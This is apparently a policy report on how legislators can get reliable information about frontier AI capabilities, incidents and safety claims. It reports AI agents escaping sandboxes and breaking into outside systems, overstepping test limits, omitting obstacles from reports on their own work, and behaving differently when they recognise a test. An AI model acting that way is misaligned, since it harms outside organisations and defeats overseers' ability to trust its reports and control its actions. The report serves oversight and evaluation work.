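- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to bring out the deception.

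Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that, during an evaluation, an OpenAI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment. It broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and five days later OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

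The incident was clearly a loss of control, but it apparently physically harmed nobody, so it would not meet California's third test. It might meet the fourth, if the agent deceived its developer and the evaluation was not meant to provoke deception. A company's lawyers could reasonably argue either way on that point, so a yearly summary could omit the incident that prompted much of the year's legislation.

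Federal drafters have tried broader definitions. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, did not require actual harm, but it left out deception by the model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That omission is serious because a model that hides its behaviour from its developer also makes the developer's other reports less reliable. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft in July, includes deception. It would also count stolen weights and loss of control without requiring an injury, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of its sponsor, Rep. Trahan. Developers would have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in the June draft, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*.

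Under the FRONTIER definition, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July escape. The broader wording will also cover minor events, as the word "release" does for laboratories. A reporting requirement can make the total easier to interpret by having the agency sort incidents by severity and list near misses separately from cases that caused damage.

### What the federal bills would give Congress

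By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed several ways for the government to learn more about AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and a revised FRONTIER Act by Lori Trahan. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

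| Proposal | Who in government would learn about models | How they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July version | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | Incident reports, audits and referrals from licensed private verifiers |
| FRONTIER, revised | A Commerce regulator | Independent verifiers, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | A Commerce regulator | Independent verifiers, with government approval required before release |
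| SAFE draft | A Commerce regulator | Government evaluators inside companies, testing models before internal or public use |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department | Mandatory evaluation of models above a computing threshold |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | CAISI | Tracking how far AI systems can develop later models by themselves |

The SAFE draft would do the most to keep the government from missing a risk, because its evaluators would test models that companies use only internally. Under FRONTIER, developers hire the verifiers, who may hesitate to upset a client. The sponsors seem to have anticipated this, since the July version would have GAO report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

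However, as a regulator learns more, Congress falls further behind unless the law also requires the regulator to share the information. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the July version of FRONTIER would give Congress three things: a copy of each emergency order restricting a model, a report twice a year on the use of those orders, and the GAO report, which goes to the House and Senate commerce committees. Incident reports would go to the Under Secretary. In July, under these rules, Commerce could have known within three days that an OpenAI agent had escaped, but Congress would have received nothing unless the Secretary then issued an order.

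A half-yearly report with no orders in it would also be hard to interpret, because the models might have been safe, the Under Secretary might not have heard of a danger, or the Secretary might have known of one and decided not to act. The committee could ask for the number of incident reports, the number of verifiers' warnings, and the reason for each decision not to restrict a model.

The emergency orders would improve on the Anthropic case. Each would have to include its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, which covers much of what the five senators asked about. A provisional order could expire after 45 days, so Congress should receive its copy within a day or two.

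The July version would also have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for incident reporting, transparency and audits, and was aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It might have cut off the incident reports that California's office is supposed to summarise, without giving Congress a summary of its own. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. Any later compromise that does override them should at least replace the lost report.

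Another bill, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would put testing in the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above the threshold would have to take part in the testing before selling a model. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced on the day OpenAI admitted the escape, would set up a framework for testing models before release.

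In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to that statement. CAISI's tracking would suit a periodic briefing well, since members could follow the same measure from one quarter to the next.

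Timing is a problem for all of these proposals. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would begin 18 months after enactment, and AI models will have changed greatly by then. Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to start again. Congress could use the annual defence bill to require CAISI to brief the committees on what it already knows, which needs no new regulator. The first briefings might be thin, but they would show members what CAISI lacks.

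### Britain and the European Union

Britain tests AI models through its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers set it up without a statute, so Parliament questions it through the usual means for a government department. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee can call ministers and officials as witnesses, and the government normally replies to a committee's report within two months. The institute also publishes research, including its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which summarises about two years of testing. But a future government could stop such reports as easily as the White House stopped CAISI's.

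Parliament has required reports on AI when enough members insisted. Peers spent months in 2025 trying to make developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used in training. They failed, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to publish a report on the subject and an economic impact assessment within nine months. Members who cannot yet pass a rule on dangerous AI abilities could seek a similar reporting requirement.

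The European Union requires more of this reporting by law. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Commission must tell the European Parliament each year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing, and must evaluate the whole act every four years. Those reports would help the Parliament amend the law, but they are too infrequent, and mostly about the wrong subject, to alert it to a new model's abilities. The incident reports go to the Commission, so members of the Parliament have to ask about them. Members of two committees have formed a working group to question officials about how they are applying the act.

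Lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic seem to agree more about what developers should publish. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus that developers should follow and publish safety frameworks. These frameworks set out a company's promises in its own words, and legislators can compare those promises with incident reports and audits.

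### Whether the facts should pass through the executive

There is a strong case for having an agency give legislators the facts about AI. Officials can compare developers using the same tests, including secret ones, while a company can speak only for its own models. Agencies can employ more specialists than committees can, and they already know how to protect classified material. ABC News reported that some people welcome CAISI's move closer to the president because it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

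The executive branch has its own interests in what Congress hears. The same administration tests models, restricts some of them, negotiates with their developers and wants American companies to stay ahead of China's. Critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry. The evidence so far does not show that they have altered any, but one instruction was enough to stop publication, and a legislature that gets all its information from one office can lose it the same way.

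Developer reports sent only to Congress would be a poor substitute for agency briefings. Committee staff could not run their own tests, and raw reports from several companies would be difficult to compare. Companies might also write more guardedly for politicians.

A committee could get much of the benefit of both by requiring developers to send each incident report to the agency and to cleared committee staff at the same time. The agency would remain the main source of analysis and would have 30 days to add its own assessment. Early reports are often wrong, so staff should treat them as preliminary, but staff would know that an incident had happened and could see whether the agency followed up.

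The same rule could cover outside auditors. In a voluntary pact with the White House, leading developers have promised to hire these auditors by 31 December 2026, but as of November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Committees should ask now who will receive the auditors' findings, before companies and auditors sign contracts that keep the findings private.

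## Reporting what AI models can do

A committee that secures a regular report on AI must also decide what the report should contain about each model. A line such as "Model X scored 60 per cent on a hacking test" will mean almost nothing a year later, when the developer has updated Model X three times, the testers have replaced half the questions and nobody remembers whether 60 per cent was a good score. The report needs capability statements, which are short entries that each describe what one model did in one test, in enough detail for a new staffer to compare them with later entries.

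### What a capability statement has to contain

Each entry should start with the exact model and version. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On the strictest measure, which requires a model to answer four related questions correctly on every try, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74 per cent. A report that named only "Claude Fable" would hide the difference. A version number can also mislead. Before the final tests, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so anyone who tested the old name after that was measuring the newer model.

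The agency should then state whether the public can use the model or only the developer can. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The leading developers have stronger models that they have not released, so "the best model" in such a study means the best one available to the public. Testers with access to a company's internal information often cannot publish what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. But METR had kept the right to disclose the removals, and it published a table showing which evidence it could and could not discuss. An agency could attach a similar table to its unclassified report.

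The entry also needs the name of the test, its edition and the date, because testers change their tests. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers time skilled people on each task, then estimate the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to 50 per cent. The result depends on which tasks are in the set. METR revised its set in January 2026 and used new, harder tasks in November, so horizons from early 2025 and late 2026 come from different tests.

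Elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, can matter as much as the choice of model. *Humanity's First Exam* reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35 per cent on its strictest measure when set to reason briefly and 68 per cent when set to reason at length. Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both settings. Because the effect differs between models, a reader who does not know the setting cannot correct for it. The agency should state the setting, the tools the model had, and how long the testers spent improving their instructions to it.

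A briefing should also explain how the testers counted refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions 1.6 per cent of the time, and counting those refusals as failures lowered its score from 67 to 63 per cent. Refusals would probably be far more common in a test of dangerous abilities. A model could then look incapable because its safeguards were working, and the committee would not learn what the model could do if someone bypassed them.

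The number of tries matters most when the risk is deliberate misuse. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of network on 10 per cent of tries. A criminal who runs it 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰), provided that one failure does not make the next more likely.

A human comparison gives members a sense of scale only if they know the conditions. People who answered a sample of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* were right 91 per cent of the time, so the best models did slightly better than one person on one try. The people had only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and they answered each question once, so their consistency is unknown. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares people using two different AI models. Those using Claude Fable 5 to speed up a model-training program needed about 4.4 hours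 to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This measures the gain from one model to another, but not how long the job takes without AI.

The margin of error can be wider than the differences that members are debating. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The true figure could therefore be less than a working day or more than a working week. Some of this uncertainty comes from estimating how long the tasks take people. In its January revision, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between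 people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Finally, the agency should list what the test leaves out. The models in *Humanity's First Exam* had no tools and answered in a single turn, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would do a job with many steps. METR (2026) reports that the time-horizon set had about 230 tasks in March 2026, and that none took a person more than 30 hours.

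### One try and every try

Officials can truthfully describe the same model as nearly perfect or as unreliable, depending on whether they require one correct answer or many in a row. Kelly and colleagues designed their study to measure this difference. They arranged the 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants, asked each model every question six times, and calculated the chance that the model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

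The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of single answers right. When the researchers required all 16 answers to be right, the average fell to 86 per cent. When they repeated one question four times without changing it, the scores were 94 to 98 per cent. Much of the drop therefore appeared only when the wording or the picture changed slightly.

A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with errors falling at random, would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61 per cent of the time. The leading models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Intermittent errors are harder for a committee to detect, because a model can pass a live demonstration and fail the same task the next day.

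A small gap between two models on one try can become a large one over repeated tries. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single answers and by 29.4 points on the 16-answer measure.

The 14 per cent failure rate probably overstates how often leading models fail simple tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong while they were writing the test.

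Time horizons depend on the required reliability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's result for GPT-5, a 2025 model, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent. A legislator who heard the longer figure and assumed the model could reliably do two hours of work would have overestimated it almost fivefold.

Which success rate matters more depends on the purpose of the briefing. If the briefing is about theft, sabotage or weapons, the committee needs to know how often a model succeeds at least once in several tries, because an attacker can discard the failures. If an agency wants to use a model to screen benefit claims, the committee needs to know how often it succeeds on every try. A report that covers both kinds of use should give the single-try rate, the at-least-once rate and the every-time rate.

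### How quickly a figure goes out of date

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the time horizon of the best public models doubles about every 3.6 months. After *t* months, the best model's horizon is therefore 2^(t/3.6) times the old figure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so reported figures now go out of date much faster than they used to.

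| Age of the figure | Times too low, doubling every 3.6 months | Times too low, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 10 | 3.3 |

The Remote Labor Index, a separate measure, shows a similar pace. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often human judges rate the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is a 16-fold rise, equivalent to doubling every 3.2 months. A legislator who learned in October 2025 that AI failed 39 out of 40 freelance projects would have been badly wrong to repeat it in November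 2026.

The match is only rough. The index is a percentage and cannot pass 100, so it cannot keep multiplying at this rate even if models keep improving. The rise was also uneven. Anthropic's own table lists about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a single model added half of the best score. A quarterly briefing could easily fall just before a jump like that.

Multiplying an old figure to bring it up to date can give a wrong result. Cotra's 12 hours dates from early March 2026. At the METR growth rate, it would have reached about 60 hours by late November, but Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours. The March figure was very uncertain and the tasks had changed. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time is more stable than the horizons, changing by less than 10 per cent in every re-analysis. Members can therefore use the table to judge how far to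 distrust an old figure, but they should ask the agency for a new test instead of calculating a new figure themselves.

The pace of progress can also change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Doublings in task length also do not represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An agency should therefore report the task lengths and avoid phrases like "twice as capable".

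These rates affect how often a committee needs a briefing. If a quarterly briefing takes place 45 days after the quarter ends, its oldest test will be four and a half months old, and the figure from that test may already be 2.4 times too low. By the next briefing it may be 4.2 times too low. Requiring the agency to test the leading models within 30 days before each quarterly briefing would cut these factors to about 1.2 and 2.2.

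Another reason for a short interval between briefings is that freely available models soon gain similar abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber abilities of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A committee that receives a report every six months could learn of a dangerous ability in a closed model at about the time criminals can download an open model with a similar ability.

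Agencies should probably brief legislators at least once a quarter. They should also notify the committee, perhaps within seven days, when a model passes a level of ability that the committee has set in advance. Frequent testing is expensive, so an agency that cannot retest every model each quarter should begin with the most capable models and the most capable open ones, and list those it skipped.

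### When a test runs out of difficulty

A test stops measuring progress once models pass nearly all of it. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February progress report (2026). A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so researchers need tasks that it often fails to estimate it. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, they know its horizon is long but have little evidence of how long. This is why the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours when no task in the set took more than 30.

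Adding harder tasks helps narrow the uncertainty. After METR's January revision, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But long tasks are costly to build, and someone has to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes a person.

Meanwhile, the agency can still report a lower bound. Suppose that a model completes all 20 tasks in a test. "100 per cent" suggests complete mastery, but a model with a true success rate of only 86 per cent would still pass all 20 about one time in twenty. A careful entry would read:

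> The model completed each of the 20 tasks on its first try. Its success rate on tasks of this kind is probably above 86 per cent. The longest task takes a skilled person about 16 hours, and the test cannot show how far beyond that the model could go. The agency expects to have harder tasks by 1 September.

*Humanity's First Exam* shows that a perfect score may reveal little. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each scored 100 per cent when only one of 16 answers had to be right, but 92 and 68 per cent respectively when all 16 had to be right.

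Every test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, because the testers may not have found the best way to use it. When a model fails a task, the agency should report that it failed under the conditions tested, not that it cannot do the task.

When an agency replaces a test that has become too easy, the committee may no longer be able to compare results from one year to the next. Legislators could require the agency to run both tests on at least one model, and to keep reporting results from the old test until it has done so.

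### Britain's trends report

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is a good template for the public part of such a report. It groups results by type of risk, such as cyber security or chemistry and biology, and shows how each measure has changed over time. It also describes the difficulty of tasks by the level of human skill they require. The 2025 edition reported that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. Legislators without technical training can understand this result and ask when models will reach the level of an experienced professional. The institute's comparison of open and closed models is just as easy to follow because it gives the gap between them in months.

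The report describes general trends and does not compare named models or developers, so members cannot see whether one company's models account for most of a rise. An American version should correct this. The agency could name the models in its report to the committee and still publish the combined trend.

The institute also cannot test a model that a company withholds. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. A trend line based on the models that companies chose to submit could miss the most dangerous one. The agency should therefore list every leading model it asked to test but could not, with the reason. Annual publication would also be too slow for the figures themselves, although it suits the longer comparisons.

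### Checkable tasks and open-ended work

Even careful tests may measure the wrong kind of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first experiments on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers by leading AI agents. If they are right, a time horizon of 27 hours on checkable software tasks does not mean that a model can replace a researcher for three days.

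The gap may come from how models are trained. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, works best when a computer can check the result automatically, as in mathematics and programming. Progress has therefore been fastest on the tasks that are easiest to turn into tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has warned that its evidence of faster progress may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

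METR's latest results also support the objection. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculated that, at 80 per cent success, projected METR horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks models handled inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam used horizons inferred from a general index of ability, not measured directly by METR, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the method alone is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

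The objection is weaker for some of the dangers that worry legislators most. An intruder can check whether an attack has worked, so tests with checkable answers are good evidence of what a model can do in cyber attacks. They are less useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, since that depends on laboratory work that no computer can score.

AI models have improved even at tasks that a computer cannot mark. The best result on the Remote Labor Index, which human judges score, rose 16-fold in 13 months, although freelance projects come with a clear brief and research often does not. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too.

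A committee can answer the objection by requiring the agency to label each result as checkable or open-ended, and to include some open-ended tasks that independent experts judge. The committee should treat findings of weakness as cautiously as findings of strength. A finding such as "Expert reviewers rejected the AI's research papers" should come with the model's name, the date and the number of papers, because a member who quotes it a year later may be as wrong as one who quotes an old score on the Remote Labor Index.

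### A specimen entry

The entry below is invented, and so are the model, the developer, the test and all the figures.

| Item | Specimen entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Finding | With tools and repeated tries, the model can probably break into a small company's network if nobody is defending it. The agency has moderate confidence in this. |
| Model and version | Model X, version 2.1, from Developer A |
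| Access | Public since 2 March 2027. Developer A also uses version 2.3 internally, which the agency has not tested. |
| Test and date | Network Intrusion Test, second edition: 40 simulated company networks, 10 to 14 May 2027 |
| Elicitation | Two engineers spent three weeks on instructions and tools. The model ran at its highest reasoning setting, and the developer switched off refusals. |
| Tries and result | Ten tries per network. The model succeeded in 220 of 400 tries (55 per cent). It broke into 34 networks at least once and 12 on every try. A typical try took 50 minutes. |
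| Margin of error | The 55 per cent figure could be anywhere from 43 to 67 per cent. |
| Human comparison | Professionals without AI made two attempts per network, of up to 12 hours each, and succeeded in 50 of 80 (63 per cent). |
| Previous result | Version 2.0 succeeded in 31 per cent of tries on the same test in February 2027. |
| Left out | Live defenders, large networks, and attacks that would take a professional more than 12 hours |
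| Next test | By 10 August 2027 |

An official who wanted to reassure the committee could summarise the same facts like this:

> A misleading version, also invented, might read: "In government testing, Model X failed to break into computer networks in 45 per cent of its attempts. It did worse than human professionals and could reliably break into only 30 per cent of the networks."

Both figures are accurate, and the professionals did succeed more often. The summary leaves out that the model got into 34 of the 40 networks within ten tries, that each try took under an hour while the professionals had up to 12 hours, and that the model's success rate had risen from 31 to 55 per cent in three months. It also doesn't mention the newer version, which nobody in government has tested.

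An official who wanted a larger budget could distort the facts the other way and announce that Model X "can break into 85 per cent of company networks". That figure comes from the same 34 successes, but the networks were simulated and had no defenders. Requiring every public summary to give all three success rates, the test conditions and the previous result would make both distortions much harder to write.

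## Reporting how safe AI models are

A developer may be able to release a model that can break into computer networks, provided that it can stop customers from using the model that way. A much weaker model can be dangerous if it tampers with systems that nobody asked it to touch. Even good capability statements therefore leave open the question members usually ask first, which is whether the model is safe. An official who answers "yes" could mean any of four things:

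- The model cannot do the harm.
- Safeguards stop the harm.
- The model does not tend to do the harm, even when it could.
- Few harmful incidents have happened so far.

A new model with weak safeguards may not have caused any incidents yet, and a model that never misbehaves on its own may still follow a criminal's instructions. For each danger, the agency should state whether it is claiming that the model has caused no incidents, that it does not misbehave on its own, or that its safeguards prevent misuse, and give the evidence for each claim it makes.

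### The evidence for each claim

The most reassuring claim is that a model is unable to do something dangerous, because this still holds if a safeguard breaks or someone steals the model. Testers support the claim by trying hard to get the model to succeed and showing that it fails, so the evidence is weak if they don't draw out the model's full abilities or if their tasks are too easy. Before Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged, based partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The committee needs to know when a claim of inability rests on this kind of judgment.

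Evidence about safeguards comes from people trying to get past them and from records showing that they were running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous material. Testing how well a filter works will not expose a gap like this unless someone also checks where and when the filter was running. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

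Developers often compare a model's safeguards with those of an older model. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to people trying to provoke harmful answers. The comparison shows progress, but a committee also needs to know how many attempts still succeed. Progress can reverse, and Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI had to adjust how its next models refuse high-risk requests after finding that they resisted manipulation less well.

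Testers learn what a model tends to do by giving it a task and some freedom, then watching. Britain's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left it connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the result is good evidence of how the model behaves but almost no evidence of whether the safeguards would have stopped it.

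A single score for good behaviour can hide a specific problem. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most behaviour tests, but they more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their own work. An agency that relies on such reports would want that result listed separately.

As with laboratories, the number of AI incidents reported depends on how hard someone looks for them. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed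 the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found all four known incidents and no others as serious, which is some evidence that the method works, although Anthropic was using its own model to check its own models.

In the spring, Anthropic could apparently have truthfully told a committee that it knew of no such incidents. A report that gives a count should therefore also describe which records the developer searched, how it searched them, and what it left out.

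How officials explain an incident matters as much as whether they report it. In all four cases, a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked this back. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, accepted that it could have handled the letter better. The misconfiguration explains how the model could reach real systems but not why it broke into them, which is the part that bears on how it will behave elsewhere.

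### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In the August 2026 edition it rated the risk from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, as low. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) evaluated the argument for that rating, using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it removed nothing.

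The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

When independent reviewers agree with a company that its model is safe, the most useful thing for a legislator to learn is why. If the reason is that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, the conclusion will stop holding as models improve, possibly within months. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first such report in 2025, it agreed that the risk was low partly because the models' abilities were limited. In a review of the February 2026 report's section on automated research, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the company's "very low"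 rating if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not do the work.

Capability tests are becoming less useful. In June, METR could not find the limits of Mythos 5's abilities, and by August Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research were no longer hard enough either. For every "low" risk rating, the agency should say whether the rating would still be low if the model were much more capable than the tests suggest.

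The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and afterwards thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Redactions can therefore change what readers conclude, although readers tend to assume that they have lost only detail. A reporting requirement could make the agency state, for each removal, whether the missing evidence makes the risk look higher, lower or about the same, which would reveal little to an attacker.

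An overall rating can also hide a warning. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. An agency should report such thresholds separately from the rating, along with any disagreement about whether a model has crossed them. It should also give the previous rating, because "low" is less reassuring to members who know that the risk from misalignment was "very low" in the previous edition.

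### What a clean result proves

Testers often report that a model never did something harmful. How much that proves depends on how many times they tried.

Suppose a model completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely. The testers can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below about 1 per cent, but they cannot say that it is zero. If people used the model a million times a day in the same way, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 failures a day.

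For any large number of clean trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer:

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Nobody can run three million trials of a task that takes hours or needs an expert to judge the result. Testing alone will never give a committee the assurance it wants about rare but catastrophic failures, so the agency also has to rely on other evidence.

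One failure in 300 trials would raise the upper limit only from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, but members will probably react far more strongly to one failure than to none, especially if it makes a good story.

Very small tests can miss even common behaviour. In the British test, Mythos 5 overstepped in 21 per cent of runs. At that rate, a team that stopped after five runs would have had almost a one in three chance of seeing no overstepping.

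When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model had gone beyond its authorised target in 0 per cent of cases in a new test prompted by the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, had done so in 48 per cent of cases. The announcement did not give the number of trials. If there were 50, the true rate for GPT-6 Astra could still be nearly 6 per cent; if there were 1,000, it would probably be below about 0.3 per cent. Committees should always ask for the number of trials behind a reported rate of zero.

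The arithmetic also assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent of each other. Three hundred rewordings of the same request provide much less evidence than 300 different requests. Unlike ordinary users, attackers search for the rare request that works, then repeat and share it, so a low average failure rate may offer little protection against them.

### When a model recognises the test

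A clean result is even weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The model might behave well when a task looks artificial and differently when it looks real.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95 per cent of tests. It would misbehave in only 0.25 per cent of trials, so a run of 300 trials would show no misbehaviour almost half the time. The testers would then report, with correct arithmetic, that the failure rate was below 1 per cent, yet the model would misbehave 50,000 times in a million real uses.

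Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In October 2025, Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told safety researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, the technical report released with the model in November 2026, recorded more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests often, sometimes without mentioning it, and expects later versions always to do so unless OpenAI changes course. This is a forecast, but it suggests that good scores from newer models may deserve less trust than the same scores from older ones.

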